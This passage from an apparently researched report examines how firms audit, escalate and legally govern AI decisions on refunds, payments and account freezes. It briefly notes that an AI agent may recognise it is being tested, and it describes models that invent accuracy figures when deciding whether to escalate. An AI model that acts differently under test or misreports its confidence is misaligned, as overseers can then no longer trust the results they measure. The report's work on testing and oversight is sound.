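1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, (1 − *r*)ⁿ has to be 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *r*), which is about 3/*r* when *r* is small, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

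| Share of decisions that are wrong | Wrong decisions per day, out of a million | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Hours, at ten minutes per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 499 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 | 4,993 |

The same formula shows what a clean result is worth. A firm that checks 300 decisions and finds no errors can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. If it makes a million decisions a day, that still allows for 10,000 mistakes daily. (For 100 clean cases the formula gives 3%. Mohammadi's 3.6% is higher because it comes from a stricter, two-sided calculation.)

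An audit that finds only a few errors gives an imprecise estimate of the error rate. If it finds three errors in 3,000 checks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.3%.

The number of checks needed depends on the error rate and hardly on the number of decisions, as long as the sample is a small part of them. A platform with a billion decisions a year needs no more checks than one with a million and the same error rate. For a small shop, 500 hours of checking may cost more than the errors do, so it makes sense for the software supplier to audit on behalf of many shops.

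This assumes that the auditor recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only 80% of them, detecting an error rate of 0.1% takes about 3,700 checks instead of 3,000.

### Which cases to pick

Suppose a platform makes a million decisions in a month. Of these, 990,000 are small refunds, of which 0.05% are wrong, and 10,000 are account freezes, of which 5% are wrong. That makes 495 wrong refund decisions and 500 wrongful freezes. The platform can afford 3,000 checks:

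| Sample | How the auditor picks | Errors she can expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3,000 from all decisions | 3 |
| Stratified | 1,500 refunds and 1,500 freezes | 76 |
| Risk-based | 3,000 from the 10,000 most suspicious cases, which contain 400 errors | 120 |

The random sample will contain only about 30 freezes. With an error rate of 5%, there is a one in five chance that none of them is wrongful, and the platform could easily conclude that its freezes are fine. A *stratified* sample divides the decisions into groups and takes a set number from each. If it includes 1,500 freezes, the platform can estimate their error rate to within about one percentage point.

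To get the overall error rate from the stratified sample, the platform has to weight each group's error rate by its share of decisions, which is 99% for refunds and 1% for freezes. Dividing the 76 errors by the 3,000 checks would give 2.5%, when the true rate is 0.1%.

The risk-based sample finds the most errors and so helps the affected customers most. But its 4% error rate applies only to suspicious cases, and the sample can't reveal any of the 595 errors elsewhere. If the platform defines "suspicious" by its existing rules, the sample will miss new kinds of fault. A sensible compromise is to use most of the checks on suspicious or serious cases and select several hundred cases completely at random. The random checks will find very few errors, so a manager under pressure to show results may be tempted to drop them.

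For blocked payments, the auditor often can't establish the truth from the records at all, which is why payment firms release a control group.

### Reviewers who don't see the answer

An auditor who first reads the agent's refusal, with its polite reason and a quotation from the policy, may look for grounds to agree. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong. If she decides each case from the evidence alone and catches 40, the firm will report an error rate of 4%. If reading the agent's reasons first makes her accept half of those 40, it will report 2%. A firm can measure this effect by hiding the agent's refusal in a random half of the cases and comparing the error rates found in the two halves.

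An audit takes longer when the system's decision is hidden from the auditor, because she has to make the whole decision herself. She should see the system's reasons after she has recorded her own, since it may have found a record she overlooked. If she and the system still disagree, a third person can settle the case, since the auditor could be wrong as well as the software.

A firm can measure how often an auditor makes mistakes by planting cases with known answers among the real ones. Suppose it plants 100 wrong refusals and the auditor catches 80. If the auditor reports that 2% of real refusals are wrong, the true figure is probably closer to 2.5%. The firm should also plant correct refusals, because otherwise an auditor who objects to every decision would get a perfect score.

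A firm can test its refund software the same way, by sending it made-up claims. Programmers have planted deliberate defects to test their checks for about half a century. Pairs of claims that differ only in one detail, such as the customer's language or the age of her account, are especially informative. If the agent pays only one of the two, the firm has found both a mistake and its cause, though if the agent's answers vary, the firm should repeat the pair several times.

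Planted cases can also make a system look better than it is, because they tend to be tidier than real ones. Mohammadi's judge did much worse on faults that arose naturally. An agent may also detect that it is being tested, as Opus 4.6 often could. The firm can reduce both problems by building test cases from old disputes, with new names and dates, and sending them through the same channels customers use. It also has to leave the test cases out of its statistics and make sure that no test freezes a real person's account.

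### Test purchases from outside

People outside the firm can also plant test cases by acting as customers. A journalist, consumer group or regulator can order headphones, return them and see whether the refund arrives. The Instacart volunteers checked prices in a similar way, without buying anything. Outsiders don't need the firm's permission to run these tests, and they experience the whole process, including waits for a human and refunds that never arrive.

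Even if 300 test returns reveal no problem, the error rate could still be 1%. If each return costs €10 in postage and lost value, the 300 would cost €3,000. Test purchases are therefore better for finding common faults than rare ones. Asking a chatbot the same question about refunds 300 times is far cheaper, and would have a good chance of revealing a false answer that it gives to one customer in 100.

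Test customers often have new accounts and no purchase history, so a fraud check may treat them more harshly than the average shopper. Outsiders also can't see how many honest payments a firm blocks, or test a freeze without risking their own money.

### Do careful firms withdraw more agents?

If monitoring works, firms that do it well should find more faults than careless ones, and a survey of large companies may show this. Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) reports that 74% of companies with an AI agent in customer communications had at some point withdrawn or shut one down because of a governance failure. The figure was 81% among companies that described their safeguards as fully mature. According to Sinch's *About "The AI Production Paradox" research* (2026), the survey questioned 2,527 managers and executives responsible for this work in January 2026, at companies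 with at least 1,000 employees in ten countries.

Sinch attributes the gap to mature firms detecting problems that others miss. "The most advanced organizations aren't failing less; they're seeing failures sooner," its product chief, Daniel Morris, said in ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*. This is plausible, and a good reason not to treat a firm that reports no failures as a model. But the survey asked whether a company had ever withdrawn an agent, and the gap could have several other causes.

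Firms with mature safeguards may be more likely to report withdrawing an agent because they run more agents. If each agent has a 25% chance of being withdrawn, a company with five has a 76% chance of at least one withdrawal and a company with six has an 82% chance, even if their monitoring is equally good. Sinch reports that in financial services, the companies with the most mature safeguards had also gone furthest in using agents. Some companies may also have built their safeguards after a failure. A company that leaks customer data in March may have strong safeguards by December and truthfully report both. Mature firms may also be quicker to withdraw an agent over a problem that others would tolerate, which would reflect different standards rather than better detection.

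The "fully mature" label is also self-reported. Ninety per cent of the companies said they were confident they were ready for such agents, and 75% of those had withdrawn one, about the same rate as the rest. Differences between industries are inconclusive. The withdrawal rate was 69% in financial services, where one might expect close supervision to reveal more faults, and 85% in professional services.

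Sinch, which sells the messaging and voice systems that such agents run on, says that an independent panel recruited the respondents and that Sinch didn't direct the findings. Still, its *Infrastructure is where the race gets decided* (2026) calls satisfaction with communications infrastructure the best predictor of success with AI. Its evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between that satisfaction and companies' confidence, the strongest among 4,656 pairs of answers, but Sinch also reports that confidence wasn't associated with fewer withdrawals.

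The reasons for withdrawal may be more useful than the rates. About 31% of companies named leaks of personal data, roughly a fifth named false statements or risks to the brand, and about one in six couldn't trace what had gone wrong. Better logs would reduce that last problem. Wrong decisions about customers' money weren't among the listed reasons, which may mean that they are rare or that they are much harder to notice than leaks. To find out whether mature safeguards improve detection, researchers would have to plant the same faults in many companies' systems and measure how long each company takes to find them.

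### Who should audit

The team that runs a refund agent knows it best and can check it every day, so that team should do the monitoring. Someone else should do the audits, because the team chose the rules and alarms, and if its bonus depends on the containment rate (the share of cases the agent handles without a human), each error the team finds counts against it. In a large company, the auditor could be an internal audit department that doesn't report to the head of customer service. Audits also have to start early. Block first audited Cash App's fraud strategy about seven years after launch.

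An outside auditor has less reason than the firm's own staff to protect the product, but one who wants next year's contract isn't fully independent. Regulators don't depend on the firm for contracts, and some can demand information it wouldn't volunteer. In Australia's case against the hotel comparison site Trivago, experts for the consumer regulator analysed the site's code as well as its input and output data. But outsiders lack knowledge of the business, and may need weeks to learn why a seller of fresh fruit should get different rules from a seller of phones.

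Statistical independence between reviewers also matters. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 4%. If they share the same training and misread the policy in the same way, together they may miss nearly 20%. The three votes in Mohammadi's experiment came from one model, and of the 42 invented promises that the majority missed, 32 were missed by all three votes. A firm whose agent and judge run on the same model should expect them to miss some of the same errors, and can test for this by giving both a set of planted faults.

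An auditor should draw the sample herself from the complete log, because a firm that picks the cases can leave out the embarrassing ones without falsifying anything. She should also repeat the audit after each major update, because the old result describes the previous version of the system. Her report should go to someone who can change the system and who must respond by a set date. Otherwise her findings may go unused for years, as the samples in the Merrill Lynch case did.

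## Passing cases to people

An auditor usually finds a wrong refusal weeks after the customer received it. Escalation can bring in a reviewer while the case is still open, if something triggers it and a reviewer has time to look. A firm has to decide what triggers escalation, when the reviewer takes over, what she sees, whether she can reverse the decision, and whether the payment, refusal or freeze takes effect before she reviews the case.

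### Triggers and handovers

| Trigger | Example | Mistakes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The agent is only 60% sure that a photograph shows damage | Those the agent is sure about |
| High stakes | Any account freeze, or a refused claim above €200 | Small ones, however many there are |
| Customer's request | She presses a button marked "speak to a person" | Those she doesn't notice or has given up on |
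| Signs of distress | Her messages become angry | Those that affect polite customers |
| Random choice | One case in 200, whatever its content | Almost all, though it shows how common they are |

A firm needs several ways of choosing which cases to pass to people, because each misses different mistakes. Jake Moffatt's question to Air Canada's chatbot was routine, the sum was modest and the answer expressed no doubt, so only a random check or a request from Moffatt could have sent the case to a person.

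Handing cases over early gives people more to review, but it can let a person step in before the customer reads a wrong answer. The reviewer needs the whole conversation and the original records, because an AI-written summary may leave out the fact that decides the case. The reviewer also needs the authority to change the result.

A refund can usually wait a few hours for review, but an instant payment is hard to recover once it has gone through. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, models a system that can hold a suspicious payment for a limited time and lets it through if no analyst has reviewed it by then. If analysts review only 600 of 1,000 held payments in time, the other 400 go through. A firm should therefore choose what happens to unreviewed cases as carefully as it chooses which cases to send for review. For example, it could pay a small refund claim automatically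 if nobody has reviewed it within two days, which would give the firm a reason to employ enough reviewers.

### How many cases people can review

Suppose a platform makes 1,000,000 decisions a day and escalates 2% of them, with each review taking six minutes. The 20,000 reviews take 2,000 hours, which requires 250 people working eight-hour shifts. If the platform employs 150 reviewers, they have 1,200 hours. The platform can raise the threshold for escalation so that only 12,000 cases reach them, or give them 3.6 minutes for each of the 20,000.

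Suppose 20,000 decisions a day are sent for review, and reviewers have time to check 12,000 of them for six minutes each or all of them for 3.6 minutes each. Suppose also that 2,000 of the decisions are wrong, and that 1,500 of these errors are among the 12,000 most doubtful cases. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see in six minutes, raising the trigger so that only those 12,000 cases are reviewed leads to 1,200 corrections. Checking all 20,000 more quickly does better only if reviewers still catch more than 60% of errors, which the platform can test by planting cases with known errors. If the platform changes neither the trigger nor the time per case, the backlog grows by 8,000 cases a day, and after five days a new case waits more than three days.

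Shorter reviews also mean more cases per shift, 133 instead of 80. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises most methods of dividing work between AI and people for assuming that a person's accuracy never changes. In its own model, reviewers improve as they get used to the task and then get worse as they tire.

A platform with enough reviewers for an average day may have far too few on a bad one. In Deng's simulation with one set of card payments, people reviewed just under half on average, but in at least one period in 20 they had to review all of them because the evidence was too weak to let the software decide any.

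### When a model should ask for help

Let *p* be the probability that an agent's decision is right, *w* the cost of a wrong decision and *r* the cost of a review. Acting alone costs (1 − *p*)*w* on average and escalating costs *r*, so the agent should escalate when

*p* < 1 − *r*/*w*

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold minimises the expected cost if the agent's estimate of *p* is accurate. If a review costs €3 and an error costs €30, the agent should escalate whenever its estimated chance of being right is below 90%. If the firm counts only €5 of the harm because the customer bears the rest, the threshold falls to 40%, and the agent will refuse claims without review even when it is more likely to be wrong than right.

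The rule assumes that reviewers are always right. If they get one case in ten wrong, escalating costs another €3 on average, and the threshold falls from 90% to 80%. A firm whose reviewers make mistakes therefore has less reason to escalate, though it might do better to improve its reviews.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested how eight language models make this choice. Each model predicted a recorded human decision, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and then chose to act on its prediction or escalate. The prompt stated how accurate a simple rule had been in similar cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Two other models escalated so readily that the estimate was above 100%. A firm's review queue could therefore grow or shrink sharply when it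 replaces one model with another, even if its instructions stay the same.

Without the sentence about accuracy, the models had to rely on their own estimates, which were too high in 201 of 304 comparisons. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the models' choices by telling them that a wrong decision cost four times as much as escalating, which puts the right threshold at 75%:

| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3.5-9B |
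|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 65% | 62% |
| Told the costs | 76% | 64% |
| More reasoning | 73% | 62% |
| Both | 87% | 79% |

After training on worked examples of the calculation, Qwen made the cheaper choice in practically every case, even on a kind of task left out of the training. When the researchers removed the sentence about accuracy, Qwen made the cheaper choice in only about 84% of cases, because it made up accuracy figures. The agent therefore mostly needs a measured accuracy for each kind of case, which the firm can get from audits. Ordinary code can then compare that figure with the threshold.

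#### Queues, and what the firm never learns

A case sent to a busy team also delays the cases behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay in the cost of escalating, so the threshold changes with the length of the queue. If a long queue adds €6 of delay to the €3 review, the agent should escalate below 70% confidence instead of 90%. This is efficient, but the same claim may be reviewed by a person on a quiet day and not in the week after a big sale. If a software fault filled the queue, the rule also cuts reviews when more decisions are wrong.

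Saketos and colleagues also address a form of the missing outcome problem, in which the system gets feedback on the AI's accuracy only from the cases it escalates. Suppose claims with a certain confidence score are right 70% of the time, but the first five that people review all happen to be right. A system that relies on this average stops escalating such claims, so the errors that would correct its estimate go undetected. If the system instead underestimates the AI's accuracy, it keeps escalating claims, and the reviews correct the estimate.

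Their algorithm therefore uses a cautious estimate, the lowest accuracy still reasonably compatible with the reviews so far, so 500 correct answers out of 500 raise the estimate much more than five out of five. They tested it on mathematics and medical exam questions, with simulated experts who were always right. Taking the queue into account made a large difference when the experts were slow, but none when they could answer every question before the next one arrived. A refund desk would also have to review a small random sample of claims to detect drift.

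### The Alibaba trial

The best evidence on what happens after a handover comes from Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping platform. In August 2024 Alibaba randomly divided 647 customer service workers into two groups. For 17 days, 302 of them supervised an AI agent in chats about standard problems and handled all other chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the agent. The workers were remote freelancers who usually handled about three chats at once.

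One monitoring program looked for frustrated customers and another for requests beyond the agent's abilities. When either raised an alarm, the supervisor took over and finished the chat. She could also step in whenever she thought it necessary. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, published in May 2026, analyses 680,676 chats, including 39,432 that were suitable for AI:

| Effect of the AI agent | Chats suitable for AI | Other chats | All chats |
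|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | −16.8% | −1.8% | −3.2% |
| Customers who came back about the same problem within a week | +2.3 points* | +0.2 points* | +0.3 points* |
| Rating, from 1 to 5 | −0.412 | +0.091 | +0.055* |

\* Not statistically significant.

The AI agent saved time, but customers liked it less. The data on repeat contacts don't establish that it solved as many problems as people did, because the margin of error runs from a fall of about half a point to a rise of about five points. When the researchers grouped the chats by hour instead of by day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points in repeat contacts.

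Customers rated only 17% of chats. They rated the two groups of workers about equally often, so a difference in who responded probably didn't cause the gap, but no one knows what customers thought of the other 83%.

#### Four ways a supervised chat could go

People took over nearly two-thirds of the chats that the agent began. The researchers compared each supervised chat with a similar one that a worker had handled without AI:

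| What happened | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program found the request too hard for the agent | 4,879 | +21% | +0.4 points* | −0.007* |
| The program detected frustration | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| The supervisor stepped in first | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points† | −0.524 |
| Nobody took over | 3,874 | −48% | −0.6 points* | −0.858 |

\* Not statistically significant. † Weak evidence (*p* < 0.1).

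The paper states the changes in duration as 19.1%, 40.8%, 9.5% and −64.6%. These are estimates on a logarithmic scale, which match percentages closely only when the change is small, so the table converts them. (By the same conversion, the 16.8% in the first table is about 15.5%.)

When the automated agent passed on a chat that was too hard for it, the chat took longer than if a person had handled all of it, but customers came back about as often and gave similar ratings. When the customer was already frustrated, the handover went badly on all three measures.

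Alibaba randomly assigned workers to the two groups but did not randomly assign chats to these four outcomes, so the researchers paired chats that were similar in 12 respects, including the kind of problem, the worker's record, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message. Pairing can't make the comparison fair for frustrated customers, because frustration develops during the chat. All the customers in the 954 chats became frustrated. The customers in the matching chats began in a similar mood, but many stayed calm, so there would be a gap even if the agent had done no harm. The true effect of the agent and the late handover is therefore probably smaller than 0.928 points.

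Selection works the other way in the chats that nobody took over, because these should be the agent's successes. But their ratings were 0.858 points lower. The customers didn't come back more often, so the researchers suggest that customers disliked how the agent communicated.

Weighting each rating effect by its number of chats gives an average fall of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.412 from the randomised comparison. Chats that were never handed over to a person account for roughly two-thirds of the fall, and chats with frustrated customers for less than a fifth. Better handovers would help the customers who are worst off, but most of the lost satisfaction came from chats that had no handover.

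### Late handovers or the wrong pay?

According to the researchers, the result with frustrated customers was poor because the program typically noticed frustration late in the chat, after several useless exchanges, and workers then expected to fail and tried less hard. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, calls this reaction learned helplessness in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, and suggests more training, incentives and recognition for workers who take over.

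The data fit this explanation, though the drop in effort was modest. After taking over from the agent, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages to frustrated customers, compared with 10.0 when the request was too hard for the agent. A language model that graded the transcripts rated workers as proactive in 44% of chats with frustrated customers and 57% of chats with hard requests, with no difference in empathy. Some frustrated customers may have left sooner, which would also reduce the number of messages.

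The evidence that early handovers work better is mixed. Customers came back about nine points less often when the supervisor had stepped in early than when the program had detected frustration. That gap is too large to be chance, but the 0.4-point gap in ratings could be. Supervisors also chose when to step in, and may have picked chats they thought they could save. Alibaba could test timing by handing over a random share of chats after the agent's second reply.

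Alibaba's pay scheme suggests another explanation. Workers earned a sum per chat multiplied by a quality bonus for ordinary chats, but were paid by volume alone for chats suitable for AI. A supervisor therefore lost no pay if an AI chat got a one-star rating, and time spent rescuing it took her away from chats that could raise her bonus.

This could explain why supervisors left so many chats to the agent and put little effort into the hardest rescues, which took longest and paid the same as any other. It could also explain why ordinary chats improved. Supervisors switched away from those chats less often, which the researchers attribute to the agent reducing their workload, but the bonus gave supervisors a reason to spend the freed time on ordinary chats.

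The volume rule doesn't explain some other results. It seems to have covered chats suitable for AI in both groups, since the paper says that it applied whether the agent or a worker handled the chat. If so, the rule alone can't explain why ratings were lower with the agent than without it. It may explain why no supervisor intervened in chats that the agent wrote from start to finish, but not why customers disliked them. Pay under the rule was also the same for both kinds of alarm, so the rule doesn't explain why workers rescued the hard requests without any loss of quality, unless those requests were also much easier to finish. To separate the two explanations, Alibaba would have to pay a random half of the supervisors the quality bonus for AI chats too.

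The August 2024 agent could attempt fewer than one in ten chats. Current models would surely do better, so the size of these effects is out of date. The reasons a worker might neglect a chat that someone else has already handled badly have changed much less.

### When the AI only advises

Seven months earlier, Alibaba had tested an assistant that suggested to workers what the problem was and how to solve it, but never wrote to customers itself. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 workers with less than a year's experience, about half of whom got the assistant for four weeks. Those workers could send, edit or ignore its suggestions, and they used it in about a fifth of their chats.

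| | AI agent with a supervisor (chats suitable for AI) | AI assistant for a worker |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote to the customer | The agent, until a person took over | The worker |
| Chat duration | −16.8% | −1.1% |
| Rating | −0.412 | +0.042 |
| Repeat contacts | No significant change | No significant change |

The assistant saved very little time, but customers were slightly happier. The two trials covered different workers and problems, so the contrast doesn't prove that advising is the better design. It fits the idea that customers mind less when a person reads each message before they see it.

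Neither trial found that more problems were solved, and Ni and colleagues give a plausible reason. The assistant could speed up the diagnosis, but workers still had to follow the same procedures and gained no authority to offer anything new. A better-informed employee may explain a refusal more clearly but still can't give a refund that the rules don't allow.

The averages combine opposite results for workers with the lowest and highest earlier ratings. The assistant appeared to raise ratings by 0.81 points among the lowest-rated fifth. Among the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.28 points and repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points. Ni and colleagues found that top workers who used the assistant spent more time in other chats and answered more slowly.

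Part of this split may be due to chance. Workers who rank last in one month have often had bad luck as well as low skill, so their ratings tend to recover, while the top group's ratings tend to fall. Among workers with the assistant, the bottom group's ratings rose by 0.80 points from one period to the next. The effect credited to the assistant is almost exactly as large, so it attributes almost none of the rise to the recovery expected without the assistant. The average effects don't have this problem, because they come from comparing whole groups that Alibaba formed at random.

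*Reactive Oversight vs. Informed Reliance* (Lin, Lan and Fu, 2025) describes another field experiment on a large shopping platform, which compared the two ways of working with AI named in the title. Service quality was higher under informed reliance, especially for complex questions and before a purchase. A language model graded the quality, so the result doesn't show whether customers found the service better.

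### Why people stop checking

A person who reads every AI message before it goes out can still approve mistakes. Le and Kunz define *AI complacency* in *When humans stop thinking* (2026) as an employee's tendency to deliberately skip checking what an AI has written. In their six online experiments, a total of 1,370 participants imagined doing a job and then accepted or rejected AI-written work that contained planted errors. In one experiment, all 160 participants worked in retail.

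Some participants read that they had to check everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager, while others read that a basic check was enough. In all six experiments, people who felt less accountable for checking were more complacent, and in the first three, complacent people were more likely to accept the errors.

Three of the experiments are especially relevant to a refund or dispute desk:

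- In a refund request, the customer had mentioned a missing charger, but the AI's report left it out. Feeling less accountable clearly went with more complacency only when the procedure was complicated and the participant also had several other urgent tasks.
- In a clinic's appointment schedule, the AI ignored a doctor's request for a break. Complacent people were less willing to check the AI's work if they were part of a team, but not if they worked alone.
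- In a warranty claim, the AI's letter blamed the customer's home power supply, though the diagnostic report pointed to a possible defect in the television. Complacent people were more inclined to trust the letter if the firm judged them by whether they followed the procedure. This link disappeared if it judged them by the result.

An overloaded reviewer with a complicated policy, several colleagues and a checklist would therefore be in the worst position on each of these factors. Many customer service departments have reviewers in this situation.

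The evidence is weaker than one might expect from the number of experiments. The main analyses use how accountable participants said they felt, rather than the instructions they were randomly given. Conscientious people may feel more accountable and also check more, whatever their manager tells them. Accountability explained little of the variation in complacency (about 7% in the first experiment), and participants faced no real consequences for accepting a bad letter. The findings are a good reason for a firm to test its own reviewers, for instance by planting errors in the AI's reports and changing what a random half of the reviewers must justify.

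### Designs the evidence favours

The Alibaba results support handing over a chat before the customer is angry. A firm can use simple rules for this, such as escalating when the agent has given the same answer twice or when a request falls outside its list of tasks. It can also assign supervision to specialists, who might notice trouble sooner. But the researchers warn that spending all day with frustrated customers could exhaust the specialists and erode their other skills.

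Paying reviewers by volume is a poor choice because they need a reason to get difficult cases right. Paying for each reversal would be no better, because it would reward reversing everything. If 100 of 400 escalated refusals are wrong, a reviewer who reverses all 400 corrects those 100 but wrongly reverses the other 300. The firm could instead have a second person decide a random sample of her cases, both reversed and upheld, without seeing her answers, and base her bonus on how often they agree. The warranty experiment supports judging people by results, but its description of a good result included the company's interests, so a firm that wants correct decisions has to leave its refund costs out of the bonus.

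Customers often know that a chat is failing before any program does, so there is a case for letting them transfer themselves to a person. None of these experiments tested such a route, so the argument rests on how late the frustration alarms came. In some cases the law requires one anyway. The firm needs enough staff to handle the requests. With a million decisions a day, reviews would take 5,000 hours a day if 5% of customers used the route. If the firm offered it only with refusals, blocks and freezes, these made up 3% of decisions, and a quarter of the affected customers used it, reviews would take 750 hours, well within the 150 reviewers' 1,200 hours. The route also has to be easy to find, even though each use lowers the containment rate.

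The agent's authority should grow in stages. At first it could draft every decision for an employee to approve. Once an audit of 300 randomly chosen drafts for refunds up to €50 finds no errors, the firm could let the agent pay those refunds within its spending limits. Employees would still decide refusals and larger refunds until the agent's drafts for each have passed their own checks.

Deng's simulation gives an example of such a decision for card payments, with a limit of 2% fraud among automatically approved payments. On one day, the records held 6,643 random checks of low-scoring payments, on average 15 days old, of which 85 (1.3%) were fraudulent. After allowing for chance, the upper estimate was 1.9%, just under the limit, so the software could approve 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments. People decided the other 490 and checked 308 of the approved ones at random. Of the approved payments,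 41 (1.5%) later turned out to be fraudulent.

The software was not allowed to block anything that day. Of Deng's three datasets, only the one with cryptocurrency transactions ever produced enough evidence to allow automatic blocking, which required that no more than 5% of blocked payments be legitimate. Because legitimate payments vastly outnumber fraudulent ones, blocking a payment is much harder to justify than approving one. Many firms nevertheless let software both approve and block payments from the first day.

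The random checks have to continue after each stage, or the firm loses the evidence that justified that stage. The software's authority also has to shrink when errors rise or the checks become too old. The firm should write this rule in advance and let the software apply it, since a manager whose costs have just fallen may be slow to send cases back to people.

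## Legal duties and their gaps

Few laws require a firm to stop letting software make decisions when its errors increase. Lawmakers have mostly imposed other duties, such as letting a person review a decision, telling customers that software personalised a price, or assessing a system's risks before using it. Often, none of these duties covers small mistakes about a customer's money.

### Review by a person

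Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have a legal or "similarly significant" effect on someone. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it, or they have explicitly consented. If the firm relies on the contract or on consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

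Having a clerk approve whatever appears on the screen doesn't exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require review by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a payment company's fraud score might count as an automated decision if shops block every payment scored as high risk.

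The regulation doesn't define a significant effect, though its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The criteria in the guidelines include how strongly and for how long a decision affects a person's circumstances or choices. Under the guidelines, a personalised price can qualify, for instance if it is so high that it effectively shuts someone out. A freeze on an account that holds the rent money very probably qualifies, but a blocked payment for €80 headphones usually won't. A refused refund is harder to classify. A lawyer could argue that it affects the customer's legal rights, but the shop could reply that she can still take her claim to court.

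Because the test applies to each person separately, it can miss large combined losses. Thousands of customers a day could each lose €20 to the same faulty software without any of them suffering a significant effect.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR so that a firm could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would replace a prohibition that has limited exceptions. A draft from the member states later dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The EU had still not settled its data protection reforms in July 2026 (EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026)).

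Britain has already loosened its restrictions on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on such decisions took effect in February 2026, a firm can let software make significant decisions on almost any lawful ground, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. The firm must still tell the customer about the decision, let her contest it and provide human intervention if she asks. For a British customer with a frozen account, the main change is that the firm no longer has to show that it needed to automate the decision.

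The EU's Digital Services Act has a stricter rule for some complaints. Under Article 20, an online platform must let users complain free of charge for six months after certain decisions, such as removing a listing or suspending an account because something the user posted was illegal or broke the platform's terms. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, so an AI system like the one Du and colleagues tested on sellers' appeals could recommend a decision on such a complaint but not make it alone.

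Article 20 doesn't cover prices, blocked payments or ordinary refund refusals. It probably doesn't cover an account frozen over a suspicious payment either, because the freeze isn't based on anything the user posted. It applies only to platforms that publish other people's content, such as marketplaces, so it doesn't cover a shop that sells only its own goods. Small platforms are exempt.

#### American rights to reach a person

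California's AB 1609 will require businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to give customers a way to reach a human, whatever the sum at stake. A company must make a good-faith effort either to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes of the request or to give the customer an appointment within one business day, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). The governor signed the law in September 2026, and its duties should apply from January 2027.

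The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft of the bill, acknowledged that chatbots answer routine questions quickly and cheaply, but warned that endless automated loops especially harm people with urgent problems such as disputed transactions. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes one such case. Hackers took the $125 in Amy Pollick's PayPal account. PayPal's chatbot offered to connect her to a person, but all four times she typed "Yes", it repeated the offer.

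AB 1609 might not help a customer in Pollick's position. Its definition of services excludes those with a free option, so it might not cover a basic payment account. It also doesn't require the person who answers to have any power over the decision, so a company could fully comply by connecting every caller within 14 minutes to an employee who can only repeat the refusal.

From January 2027, people in Colorado who receive an unfavourable automated decision can ask for a review by a trained person who can overturn it, but only if the decision is "consequential", as in credit, housing or employment. A customer wrongly refused an $80 refund may therefore have no right to a review there. In California, the same customer may reach a person, but one without the authority to overturn the refusal.

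California's food delivery law, AB 578, requires platforms to let customers reach a person promptly when automation can't solve their problem, as Customer Experience Dive reports. According to *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human* (Morehouse, 2026), platforms must also pay full refunds to the original payment method, so a credit in the app isn't enough. A customer whose food never arrived has a clearer remedy than one whose headphones were the wrong model.

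### Notices and bans on personalised prices

Since 2022, online shops in the EU have had to tell customers when they use automated decision-making to personalise a price. They don't have to reveal what data they used or whether the price went up. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, requires a notice beside the price that reads "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The law exempts insurers and many financial firms. A retailers' association challenged it as a violation of free speech, lost in October 2025 and appealed.

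More recent American laws mostly prohibit the practice, but within different limits. The dates below for state laws come mainly from *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a survey by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The dates for the city and the pending state bill come from *New York City bans surveillance pricing* (Berthiaume, 2026).

| Place | Status | What the rule restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | In force since October 2026 | Higher food prices for a particular customer, based on her data, at large food shops and delivery services |
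| Connecticut | From July 2027 | Personalised prices at shops and delivery services; many other online sellers must give a notice |
| New Jersey | From August 2027 | Personalised prices for groceries and household goods |
| New York City | Approved by the council in November 2026 | Personalised prices for goods and services of all kinds |
| New York State | Passed in June 2026; the governor has until 31 December to sign | Personalised prices for most goods and services |

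California's surveillance pricing bill missed its final deadline on 31 August (Gizmodo, *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*).

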